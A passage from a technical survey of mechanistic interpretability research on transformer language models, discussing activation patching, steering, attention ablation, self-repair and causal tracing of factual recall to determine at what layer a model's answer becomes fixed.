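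The table shows the layer from which patching the last token reliably carried over the relation (such as "language of") and the layer from which it reliably carried over the specific answer. Agarwal tested every second layer and counted patching as reliable once its success rate exceeded 40% at two tested layers in a row.

| Model | Layers | Relation carries over | Answer carries over | Relative depth of the answer |
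|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 64% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 63% |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 89% |

The transfer depth therefore depends on what the patch has to transfer. In Qwen2.5-3B, a patch at layer 20 can change the type of answer but usually can't replace one capital with another. The transfer depth also varies between models on the same prompts, from 63% to 89% of total depth. A boundary found in one model may therefore not hold in another, even as a relative depth.

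The handover also appears when researchers steer the model instead of replacing whole vectors. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters which month comes a given number of months after another. There are 144 such questions, and the models answered 70% to 95% of them correctly. To steer the input, they averaged the vectors for each month at a given layer, subtracted the average for the month in the prompt from the average for another month, and added the difference to the vector at the month's token. To steer the output, they grouped the prompts by the month the model predicted and did the same with the vectors at the last token.

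Steering the input month worked best in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and steering the last token worked best in roughly the last third. The input and the answer are both months, so the researchers also steered the token for the number of months to check that this overlap wasn't causing the result. That worked in the early layers too.

Late steering works in Agarwal's models as well. Adding a particular answer's direction in late layers produced that answer in 43 to 95% of cases, but adding it in middle layers did so in only 1 to 25%. In reFlow, by contrast, steering the last token had no effect after layer 18. One likely reason is that the reFlow experiment built its direction from the recipes of ten words, whereas Agarwal, like Haim and McNamee, calculated directions from the model's own internal states. The reFlow result may therefore reflect the choice of direction more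 than the depth at which a model fixes its answer.

### Sudden flips and gradual changes

*We Can Predict Which Layer Will Matter Most* (March 2026) reports a "causal commitment transition" at 62 to 71% of the depth in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The study is small and was posted on Zenodo, an open repository that doesn't require peer review. Swapping part of the residual stream between two runs had almost no effect on the output below the transition depth, but immediately flipped the output at or above that depth. Swapping in random vectors, swapping a run with itself and shuffling the positions did not reproduce the transition.

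Swaps at the answer position should produce this pattern, because swaps at the source position fail in late layers and swapping all positions works at any depth. The study's "commitment" is therefore most likely a transfer depth, not a last effective layer. The narrow range is also less impressive than it looks, because each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers is about 8% of its depth.

The study's main argument is that probes and patches seem to disagree because they measure different things. Probes show internal states changing gradually from layer to layer, whereas patching produces a sudden change in behaviour. Part of the suddenness comes from measuring behaviour by the top-ranked word, which either changes or doesn't. In the invented example, the recovery at "is" rises only from 0.35 to 0.60 between layers 18 and 20, but that is enough to change the answer. The choice of measure can't explain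 all of the suddenness, because the study also reports a large shift in the score margin between the competing answers.

Haim and McNamee found a similar contrast between gradual and sudden changes. They took Wikipedia passages that all ended in a full stop and compared the vectors at the full stop. Since the last token was always the same, any difference between the vectors had to come from the context. They tested whether vectors that were further apart led to more different predictions. This correlation rose gradually with depth and did not jump where the effect of steering moved from the input to the last token.

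They also measured how many directions the vectors vary in, using the participation ratio

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along direction $i$. If the vectors vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. For the full stops, it rose and fell in the early layers and then levelled off, well before the last third of the model. So this measure doesn't mark the handover either.

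According to Haim and McNamee, the angle between two vectors in the late layers reflects how similar their predictions are. A vector's length carries information about the context that doesn't determine the prediction. This follows partly from the architecture, because the model rescales the last layer's vector to a standard length before scoring the words. Length can still matter before the last layer, since an update of a given size turns a short vector more than a long one.

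### Switching attention off

Patching shows where the information is at a given depth, but it doesn't directly show whether the model still needs to move any of it. Researchers can test this by disabling attention.

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) combined the two methods on sums of numbers with up to three digits in Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. Almost all the sums had three-digit results, which the model writes as a single token, so one forward pass produces the whole answer. Yan patched either the last token of the prompt or all the other tokens together. Up to layer 16, the other tokens controlled the answer in about 99% of cases and the last token in none. From layer 17 on, the last token controlled it every time.

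Yan then removed the attention output in every layer from a chosen one to the end of the model. Accuracy fell to about zero when the removal started at layer 17, but at least 99.9% of the previously correct answers remained correct when it started at layer 18. Attention in layer 17 therefore completes the transfer, and the remaining 15 layers can produce the result from the last token alone. Layer 17 is 53% of the way through the model and earlier than layer 20, where Agarwal found that answers carry over in the same model, but the two studies used different prompts and criteria.

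Interventions can still change the answer after layer 17. Yan edited single digits at the last token in later layers. To turn 423 into 453, for example, the edit subtracts a direction for a 2 in the tens place and adds one for a 5. Such edits worked when Yan calculated the directions from sums with the same hundreds digit. Directions from sums with a different hundreds digit mostly failed, but they worked after a rotation that adjusted them to the new context. Someone who had tried them only without the rotation might have concluded that the answer was already fixed.

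An earlier study, *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024), disabled attention more selectively. It gave Gemma-2-9B yes-or-no questions that depend on a clue in the prompt. In one set, the clue determined the meaning of an ambiguous word. For example, a mention of a fishing rod showed that "bank" meant a riverbank. In another set, the clue was that a country had renamed its capital. In the third, it was the gender of a person in a certain profession, sometimes against the stereotype. Each item came with two questions, one whose answer was "yes" and one whose answer was "no", and the model had to get both right, which random guessing would do 25% of the time.

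The model did very well without distractions, so the researchers added unrelated Wikipedia sentences until accuracy was close to 50%, where an edit could either raise or lower it. They then blocked attention from all other tokens to the clue, five layers at a time. Blocking it in early layers reduced accuracy, while blocking attention to the unrelated sentences improved it. Both effects ended about halfway through the model. The logit lens began to distinguish runs that ended in a right answer from those that ended in a wrong one at almost the same depth, around layer 20 of 42.

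This agreement between reading and intervening makes the halfway point more convincing, but the two methods measure different steps. Once information from the clue has reached "bank", blocking attention to the clue has no effect, even if the information still has to move from "bank" to the question. Blocking only five layers at a time also can't rule out that other layers supply the same information. Yan's method rules this out for addition by removing attention from all the remaining layers at once.

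Lepori and colleagues explain the model's errors as a race between two processes. The vector at "bank" has to incorporate information about the fishing rod before the vectors at the question's words incorporate information from "bank". Both processes run through the same layers, and the second can start before the first has finished. If the question's vectors draw on "bank" too early, they get its more common meaning, and the model answers as if the prompt were about a financial institution. The vector at "bank" may reach the right meaning a few layers later, but by then the question's vectors no longer draw on it.

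They tested this by taking the vector at "bank" from a later layer and inserting it at an earlier one in a new run on the same prompt, so that information from the clue was available sooner. This made more answers correct, but an inserted vector also passes through some layers twice, and the extra processing might have helped. To rule this out, they held the vector constant between the two layers, and the improvement was similar. Copying the vector from a prompt without distracting sentences also helped.

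These gains are optimistic estimates, because the researchers tried many layers for each pair of questions and counted a success if any choice worked. However, random noise improved accuracy only slightly, even with 20 attempts at each tested layer, so timing seems to cause some of the errors. It doesn't explain all of them, since in some failed runs the vector at "bank" didn't seem to encode the right meaning at any layer.

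If the race account is right, the boundary can come before the model has finished interpreting the prompt. A probe at "bank" in a late layer could then find the correct meaning even when the model gives the wrong answer.

### How small a change counts as none

Yan's results change so abruptly that the choice of criterion hardly matters. For more gradual curves, researchers have to decide how much the output may change before they say that an edit had an effect. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, make this choice part of the definition. Their critical depth is the earliest layer from which a sustained intervention changes the output by no more than a set tolerance, and for which the same holds at every later starting layer:

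$$k_{\mathrm{crit}}(t) = \min\left\{k : D\big(p_{\mathrm{full}}^{(t)},\, p_{\mathrm{int}}^{(t;k')}\big) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } k' \ge k\right\}$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{full}}^{(t)}$ is the normal prediction at token $t$, and $p_{\mathrm{int}}^{(t;k')}$ is the prediction when the intervention runs from layer $k'$ to the end. $D$ measures the difference between them, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. As with the readout depth, a layer doesn't count if the condition holds there but fails at a later layer.

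Nishikawa and colleagues tested Pythia-410M, a small model from 2023 with 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23. They removed the attention output at every position except the last and measured how the entropy of the next-word prediction changed at individual tokens. Entropy is low when the model favours a few words and high when it spreads the probability over many. Without this intervention, the entropy in a sentence about neural networks was 2.07 after "recognition" and 4.66 after "symbolic".

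The effect of the intervention declined as it started later, but the decline was slow and uneven. For "recognition", starting at layer 14 changed the entropy by 0.25, while starting at layer 16 changed it by 0.63. The researchers did not choose a tolerance or report any critical depths. Applying several tolerances to their measurements gives the following values:

| Tolerance for the change in entropy | Critical depth, "recognition" | Critical depth, "symbolic" |
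|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 22 | 20 |
| 0.1 | none | none |

With a tolerance of 1.0, "recognition" settles seven layers before "symbolic", but with a tolerance of 0.2 it settles two layers after "symbolic". At 0.1, neither token has a critical depth, because removing attention from the last layer alone causes a change larger than 0.1. The tolerance therefore determines both where the boundary lies and which token appears to settle first.

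Entropy is also an imperfect measure of whether an answer has changed. It stays the same if two words swap probabilities, and it can change a lot while the same word remains the most likely. Nishikawa and colleagues removed either attention or the MLPs at all positions and recorded, for the last token of another prompt, the new rank of the word that the model originally ranked first. Removing the MLPs from layer 16 on left that word in first place but changed the entropy by 4.5, so the top word looks settled at layer 16 even though the MLPs from there on still change the probabilities considerably.

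The choice of threshold matters much less when the curve is steep. Agarwal repeated the analysis with required success rates from 20% to 50%. The layer at which the specific answer carried over moved by at most two in any model, while the layer for the relation moved by 8 to 10 (from 4 to 14 in Llama-3-8B). A single layer number therefore describes fairly well where the specific answer arrives at the last token, but for the relation that number depends largely on the threshold.

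## Does a failed intervention prove that the answer was already fixed?

Suppose that steering a model towards "Paris" at layer 10 changes its answer from "Rome" to "Paris", but the same edit at layer 30 leaves the answer unchanged. This doesn't prove that the model fixed its answer between the two layers. The edit at layer 30 may have been too weak, or used the wrong direction or token position, or later layers may have cancelled it. If the researcher judged only the end of a long reply, the edit may have worked at first, before the model returned to its original answer.

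### A push of constant length gets weaker with depth

In most transformers, the norm (length) of the residual stream vector grows with depth because every layer adds an update to the vector. If the updates are equally long and unrelated in direction, the norm grows with the square root of their number. If they instead point roughly the same way as the existing vector, as *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes for early training, the norm grows in proportion to their number. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found exponential growth in a range of trained models, which requires longer updates in later layers. In GPT-2 XL, the norm rose by an average of about 4.5% per layer, or about eightfold over 48 layers.

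A steering push of length 10 is 20% of the residual stream vector's length at an early layer where the norm is 50, but only 2.5% at a later layer where the norm is 400. If the push is at a right angle to the vector, it turns the vector by 11° in the first case and 1.4° in the second. Each layer rescales the vector before using it, so the push's effect depends on its relative size, and the later push would need a length of 80 to match the earlier one. The early push also shrinks in relative terms as later layers add their updates, but many layers can still respond to it and amplify its effect.

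If the norm in reFlow grew at the same rate as in GPT-2 XL, a push of constant length would have less than half its original relative size at layer 18 and about a quarter at layer 30. That could produce an apparent boundary even if the model were equally easy to change at every layer. But *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that rescales the stream after every update to keep its norm roughly constant, so researchers have to measure the norm in the model they are testing.

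Steering too strongly can also make an answer look already fixed. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) steered single features in two Gemma models, using the same set of coefficients at every layer. In the 2-billion-parameter model, steering stopped working at layer 24, 92% of the way through. The researchers attribute this to a jump in the norm, from about 75 at layer 22 to 188 at layer 24, which made the same coefficients push about 2.5 times as hard and left the text incoherent. In the 9-billion-parameter model, steering at 86% of the depth was instead too weak for most features, which needed larger coefficients than the researchers had tested. The tested coefficients were still strong enough for 54 features.

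Fixed coefficients can even make late layers look better than early ones. In Gemma 2 2B, *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that large coefficients applied in early layers harmed performance, and that intervening in later layers was generally more effective.

### Why the last layer can't have a boundary for every edit

At the last layer, the strength needed to change an answer follows directly from the scoring step. Let $w_a$ be the row of the scoring matrix for the model's answer and $w_b$ the row for another token. Leaving out the rescaling for now, the answer's lead over the other token is

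$$m = (w_a - w_b) \cdot h_L$$

Now add a push of length $s$ that points from the answer's row towards the other token's row:

$$h_L' = h_L + s\,\frac{w_b - w_a}{\lVert w_b - w_a \rVert}$$

The new lead is $m - s\,\lVert w_b - w_a \rVert$. It becomes negative as soon as

$$s > \frac{m}{\lVert w_b - w_a \rVert}$$

so a large enough push always takes the lead away from the original answer.

In the toy model with the tokens "the", "Paris" and "Lyon", the final vector was (0, 4), and "Paris" led "Lyon" by 2. The "Lyon" row minus the "Paris" row is (−1, −0.5), which has a length of about 1.12, so adding any vector longer than about 1.8 in that direction puts "Lyon" ahead.

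Dividing the whole vector by its length doesn't change the order of the tokens, and any fixed weights the model then applies to the entries can be treated as part of the rows. Older models such as GPT-2 also add a fixed offset, which complicates the arithmetic, but patching the whole vector still works there. The derivation guarantees only that the original answer no longer comes first. The chosen token might not replace it, because the push might raise a third token even more.

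The same calculation shows how the norm can mislead. The vectors (0, 4) and (0, 40) give identical predictions after rescaling, but changing the answer takes a push of about 1.8 for the first and about 18 for the second. A push of length 5 would therefore change the answer only for the first vector, although the model is equally confident in both.

At the answer position, the layer after which edits can no longer change the answer is defined only for a given type of edit and a maximum strength. The position of the edit matters just as much, because even the strongest edit at "France" has no effect after the last layer.

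### The wrong direction or position

Some directions have far more influence on the output than others at the same layer. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, tested ten instruction-tuned models with 7 to 120 billion parameters while they continued short story openings. Guda rotated part of the vector at about 70% of the depth for every generated token. Only 1.7% of the continuations stayed essentially the same when the rotation affected the 12 directions along which the prompts differed most, compared with 67% when it affected 12 random directions.

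Someone who had tried only the random directions might have concluded that the text was mostly settled by that depth. However, the comparison used equal numbers of directions without matching the size of the change. The vector probably has larger components along directions in which it varies a lot between prompts than along random ones, so rotating those directions moves it further. Yan's digit edits are a cleaner example because late edits that had failed began to work once a rotation adjusted their direction.

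The position that controls the output can also change with depth, as it did with the rhymes in Gemma-3-27B. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studied how models recover from prompts with corrupted tokens. In a 10-layer model, patching the corrupted positions at layer 0 had about 20 times the effect of patching clean ones. By layers 3 and 4, patching the corrupted positions had almost no effect, and most of the effect came from patching the clean ones, especially the final position.

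### When other parts of the model compensate

Researchers often test a component by deleting its output, which is called ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer is ablated, another layer compensates, an effect known as self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) traced part of this effect to the rescaling step and part to neurons that normally work against the deleted component.

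Such a neuron can hide an effect. Suppose that an attention head adds 10 to the lead of "Paris" and a later neuron responds by subtracting 7, for a net contribution of 3. Deleting the head also removes the neuron's response, so the lead falls by only 3. The drop is smaller than 10 because the neuron has stopped subtracting, although the neuron seems to have repaired the damage.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this explanation on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the score margin behind the verdict. The researchers changed the signal from these neurons in steps and measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict. They describe the contribution as a straight line:

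$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the signal is neutral, and −1 when the signal has the value from the opposite statement. The constant $a$ is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and a negative $\gamma$ means the component counteracts the signal.

Of the 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The lines also predicted responses at intermediate values left out of the fit, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. A backup that switched on only after damage would have produced a bend. The rescaling step explained at most 4.5% of the response the researchers checked. These results come from a single task, and they chose components connected to words like "true" and "false", so the share of opposing components may be different elsewhere.

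Their scale also shows that deletion is a poorly controlled edit. Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one. Setting it to 0 on the true statement moves it far past 4, to $\lambda = -5$, and gives a much stronger signal for "false" than the false statement does. On the false statement, the same deletion moves the neuron further away from 6, to $\lambda = 5$, which strengthens the signal for the answer the model was already giving. If the model still answers "false" after this deletion, that is no evidence that the answer was already fixed.

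Compensation also happens in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, a layer's update tends to point partly against the previous layer's, mostly in the first two thirds of the model. When they doubled a layer's update, the next layer opposed it more strongly. For a small push $\delta$ along certain directions, the next layer adds roughly $\mu\delta$, which leaves $(1+\mu)\delta$. Many of the directions that mattered most had a $\mu$ close to −1, so a push of length 10 along one of them would almost vanish. Others had a $\mu$ of around 0.5, so the same push would grow to about 15.

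Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is why steering often needs extreme strength. The correction became less effective once they more than doubled the earlier update. But they amplified the model's own updates rather than steering directions, so the connection to steering is still a hypothesis.

Guda's models recovered almost completely from a narrow edit. A single edit at about 12.5% of the depth rotated the part of the vector that lies in a few important directions by an average of 102°. By the second-last layer, the angle was below 5° in every model and below 2° in eight of the ten. Dilution explains some of this drop, because later layers add much the same updates with or without the edit. But if those updates made that part of the vector eight times as long, dilution alone would only reduce the angle to about 8°, so the later layers probably also corrected some of the change.

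How much a model compensates also depends on its training. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, trained two small models with the same six-layer design, one to predict the next token from every layer and the other from only the last. Ablating two attention heads in the last layer reduced the probability of correctly capitalised words by 11.4 percentage points in the first model and by 2.1 in the second, though on only eight test cases. No later layer could have compensated for the loss of these heads, so the drop was probably smaller in the second model because other components already held the same information or because the model relied less on those heads.

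When an early edit fails, a good explanation is that later layers compensated for it. This explanation is weaker when an edit works at layer 10 but fails at layer 30, because fewer layers remain to cancel the edit at layer 30. In that case, the first things to check are the edit's strength, direction and position.

### When the model recovers later in the text

An edit can change the next token without affecting the finished answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards an unrelated topic at every generated token. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain probability while being steered towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation,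 although the steering was still active. Another model graded the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved this way in 3.8% of its replies, compared with less than 1% for the four smaller models. Without steering, none of 7,892 replies contained a restart. Recovery was most common at intermediate steering strengths, because weak steering had little effect and strong steering made the text incoherent.

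Off-topic text alone can trigger a correction, even without any steering for the model to detect. When the researchers gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic reply, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, more often than under steering. It is harder to explain why the steered model stays on topic after a correction. Under steering, continuations scored 8.7 with no earlier text and 30.4 after a relevant passage of matched length, but the model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. The wording of the correction may provide better context than an ordinary passage, or some internal process may be counteracting the steering.

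These recoveries are too rare to explain a boundary that appears on nearly every prompt, but they do show that an edit can change the next token without changing the finished answer. An edit can also leave the next token unchanged and alter later text. When Guda rotated a second group of directions, which varied less between prompts, the text first changed after five or six tokens on average, so a test of only the next token would often have missed the effect.

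### Late edits can act sooner than early ones

Guda also tested whether a much larger edit has less effect at a late layer. The ten models continued 84 prompts, including stories, code, mathematics and text in several languages. Guda set aside the direction of the predicted token and the directions along which the prompts varied most, which left more than 99% of the dimensions. One edit scrambled the rest by shuffling its entries and flipping some of their signs, and the other halved its length. Guda applied each edit only once, before the first new token.

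| Edit | Depth | Output unchanged | First token changed | Average position of the first change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scramble | 12% | 6.1% | 64.8% | 4.1 |
| Scramble | 70% | 9.6% | 83.3% | 1.5 |
| Halve the length | 12% | 38.8% | 12.4% | 18.0 |
| Halve the length | 70% | 47.4% | 28.5% | 10.4 |

Both edits changed the first token more often at 70% of the depth than at 12%. Guda attributes this to there being fewer layers left to absorb the change. But the later edits also left slightly more outputs completely unchanged. This may be because a late edit alters fewer of the internal states that later tokens draw on, so if the first token stays the same, the rest of the text is more likely to stay the same too.

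This result doesn't contradict studies in which late edits fail, because those studies used different edits and counted different outcomes. Scrambling rotates most of the vector by roughly 90 degrees, which moves that part by about 1.4 times its length, while a steering push may be only a few percent of the vector's length. Late edits at the source position fail for a different reason, because the information has already moved elsewhere.

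The result also isn't evidence that a factual answer can still change at 70% of the depth. Guda counted any difference in wording as a change, and most scrambled outputs differed only slightly from the original. In one, Gemma 9B still offered sympathy and help to someone who felt ill, but began with "Drat!". Changing a sentence's wording at a late layer is easier than making the model give a particular different answer. Guda also compared only two depths, so the effect could decline closer to the output.

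### Controls for a convincing test

To compare layers fairly, researchers can set the length of a push as a fraction of the vector's norm. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses

$$h_l' = h_l + c\,\lVert h_l \rVert\,\hat{d}$$

where $\hat{d}$ is a direction of length 1 and $c$ is the relative strength, which the study varies from 0 to 1. With $c = 0.2$, the push has a length of 10 where the norm is 50 and 80 where it is 400. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) uses the same scaling to compare models of different sizes. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) keeps raw coefficients but also reports the push relative to the typical norm at that layer. Another option is to match the angle by which the vector turns, as *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) does to separate the effects of direction and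 length.

Reporting the smallest strength that changes the answer at each layer is more informative than using a single relative strength, because the same fraction of the norm may do little at one layer and make the text incoherent at another. If the smallest strength rises steadily with depth from 5% to 60% of the norm, the answer becomes harder to change, but there is no sharp boundary. If no strength changes the answer without making the text incoherent, the case for a boundary in that direction is much stronger.

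Editing along random directions with the same relative strength shows how much change any disturbance would cause. McKenzie and colleagues used a similar control when they switched off 26 internal features associated with self-correction. Switching off those features reduced the number of replies with a restart by 25%, while switching off random features with similar activity did not reduce successful recoveries. Guda's rotations showed that random edits can do harm, so researchers have to measure their effect instead of assuming it is zero.

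The test should cover the source position, the answer position and the tokens in between, separately and together. It should include every layer, because results can change completely within two layers, as they did in the smaller Gemma model. At each layer, the researcher should record the score margin for the next token as well as the full reply.

Researchers also need to compare a failed steering edit with an edit that replaces the whole vector at the same layer and position with the vector from another prompt. If the replacement changes the answer, the steering failed because of its direction or strength. If the replacement fails too, the difference between the two prompts at that position no longer affects the answer, though another position may still control it.

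## At what depth is a recalled fact settled?

Researchers have studied the recall of simple facts in more detail than most other tasks. A typical prompt names a subject, such as the Space Needle, and a relation, such as "is in the city of", and the model has to supply "Seattle". *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "canonical picture" of recall. Early and middle MLPs add stored information about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. Information about the relation then moves to the answer position, where attention heads in later layers use it to extract the right attribute from the subject's vector. Because these steps happen at different depths, studies that measure different steps find that a fact is settled anywhere from the first fifth of the model to its last layer.

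### Causal tracing and attention knockout

The first step of this account comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that compares a prompt with a damaged copy of itself:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the vectors at every position and layer.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and run the model again, so that it usually loses the right answer.
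3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one vector at one position and layer to its saved value.

The indirect effect of that vector is the probability of the right answer in the third run minus its probability in the second. On 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token at layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at this token recovered as much as 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

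To check that the MLPs are responsible, Meng and colleagues restored a vector while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their values from the noisy run. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, but vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. An early vector therefore helps only because later MLPs process it, and that processing is largely complete by the higher layers.

Causal tracing shows which vectors contain enough information to restore the answer, but not when that information moves. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tested the timing in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* with attention knockout, which stops the answer position from attending to chosen tokens in a window of several layers. They used about 1,200 correctly recalled facts for each of two models, GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J. Blocking attention to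 the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35 to 45% in earlier layers. Information about the relation arrived first, whether the relation came before or after the subject in the prompt. Agarwal later found the same order in newer models using patching experiments.

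Geva and colleagues also used the logit lens to examine the subject's vector. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 top-ranked tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

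For the extraction step, they applied the scoring matrix to each update that attention adds at the answer position. For 68.2% of the facts in GPT-2 XL, at least one of these updates had the model's final answer as its top word. The same was true of MLP updates for 31.3% of the facts, so attention usually extracts the answer, but not always. In 30.2% of the extractions, the weights of an attention head linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer, so attention heads seem to store some facts too, in addition to the early MLPs.

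### Tests on newer models

Several groups have repeated causal tracing on models newer than GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. *Moir* (2026) covers three models, each before and after instruction tuning, with 100 facts per version. The table shows the depth at which restoring the vector at the subject's last token had the largest effect.

| Model | Layers | Peak before tuning | Peak after tuning | Relative depth |
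|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 11 | 12 | 34–38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 8 | 14 | 22–39% |

In GPT-2 XL, the peak was at 31% of the depth. The early site therefore exists in newer models too, but its relative depth varies about threefold. The apparent shift in Qwen3-8B is weak evidence that tuning moves facts. Only 48 prompts were usable before tuning and 41 after, and the study divides each effect by the gap between the clean and noisy runs. A prompt with a gap of 0.02 whose probability rises by 0.1 counts as an effect of 5, so a few such prompts can determine the average. The average effect at the tuned model's peak was 1.11, so restoring one vector appeared to more than undo the damage.

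Other results suggest that the peak is better treated as a broad range. In Gemma-2-2B, *Circuit-Diff* (2026) chose layers 3 to 10, where the effects of switching off MLPs and switching off attention differed most. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a rule's formula and verbal description peaked in earlier layers than concrete instances of the rule.

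Newer models may also differ in which components matter for recall. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Most GPT and Llama models followed the standard account. In Qwen models, restoring early attention outputs at the subject had a large effect. Choe and colleagues conclude that these models store many of their facts in attention.

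However, their own tests gave conflicting results. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, cutting out the attention layer with the most concentrated effect reduced the restored probability by only 8%, while cutting out the corresponding MLP reduced it by 84%. Yet blocking five consecutive attention layers substantially reduced subject-related words. They trust the second test more because information can bypass a single missing layer. But early attention also has to combine the tokens of a name before an MLP can recognise it, so blocking those attention layers would do harm even if the MLPs stored every fact. The results are more consistent about depth than about which components are responsible. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) likewise found an early site at the subject and a middle-to-late site at the last token in every language model it tested.

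Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, measured the layer after which the subject's vector needs no further processing. They took the vector after a given layer and used it in place of the subject's vector at every later layer. If the answer stayed the same, the later updates at the subject's tokens were unnecessary. Across 2,000 facts per model, the first layer at which the answer stayed the same averaged 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and 7.97 in Qwen3-8B, which has 36. Some facts needed 15 or even 20 layers. The averages may be slightly too low, because the researchers recorded the first layer that worked without checking that later ones worked too.

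When a fact is ready at layer 5, the answer can still change. When Hochman and colleagues overwrote the subject's vector after this point with another entity's, the model stopped giving the right answer in over 99% of cases, because the other positions still had to read the subject. The finished vector was often not enough by itself. When the layers up to that point held another entity's vectors and only the later layers held the finished one, Llama failed to give the right answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56%. Attention evidently also uses some of the subject's earlier vectors.

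They also searched for the smallest set of layers that could produce each fact. These sets usually contained several layers and often skipped some in between. For more than 80% of the facts, they found a second set that also worked and ended much deeper, at layer 13.9 on average in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen. They found these second sets by intervening on the model, so it may not use them in an ordinary run. But the second sets explain why blocking a fact at one depth doesn't necessarily remove it.

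### Why tracing a fact doesn't show where to edit it

Meng and colleagues used their result to choose where to change a model's weights. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats an MLP's output matrix $W$ as a memory that maps a key for the subject to a value with its attributes. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes the subject's key $k_*$ and searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". It then makes a small change to the matrix so that

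$$\hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, edits should work best at the layers with the strongest tracing effect. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They edited each fact at nine layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at that layer.

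| Information used to predict an edit's success | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. Hase and colleagues then tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variance in edit success.

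The 94.7% mostly reflects whether the edit was at the last layer, where an edit at the subject always comes too late to affect the answer. ROME's average score was above 96% at every other tested layer, so it failed too rarely there for tracing to predict much. The other methods left more variation to explain, and tracing still added little, so the main conclusion holds.

Tracing identifies which vectors carry the fact in an ordinary run, while editing tests where a change can override what the other layers contribute. ROME optimises its new value until the model gives the desired answer, so the value only has to outweigh the original fact, whichever layers supply it. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Hochman and colleagues add that recall takes several steps, and an edit can succeed by changing any step that the answer needs.

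ROME still worked at layer 25 of 28 in GPT-J, whereas replacing the input word's vector in late layers almost always failed in the models Agarwal studied. An optimised edit can apparently use the little attention that remains in the last few layers. But ROME changes the weights, which also apply at other positions, so its edit may act on the answer position directly.

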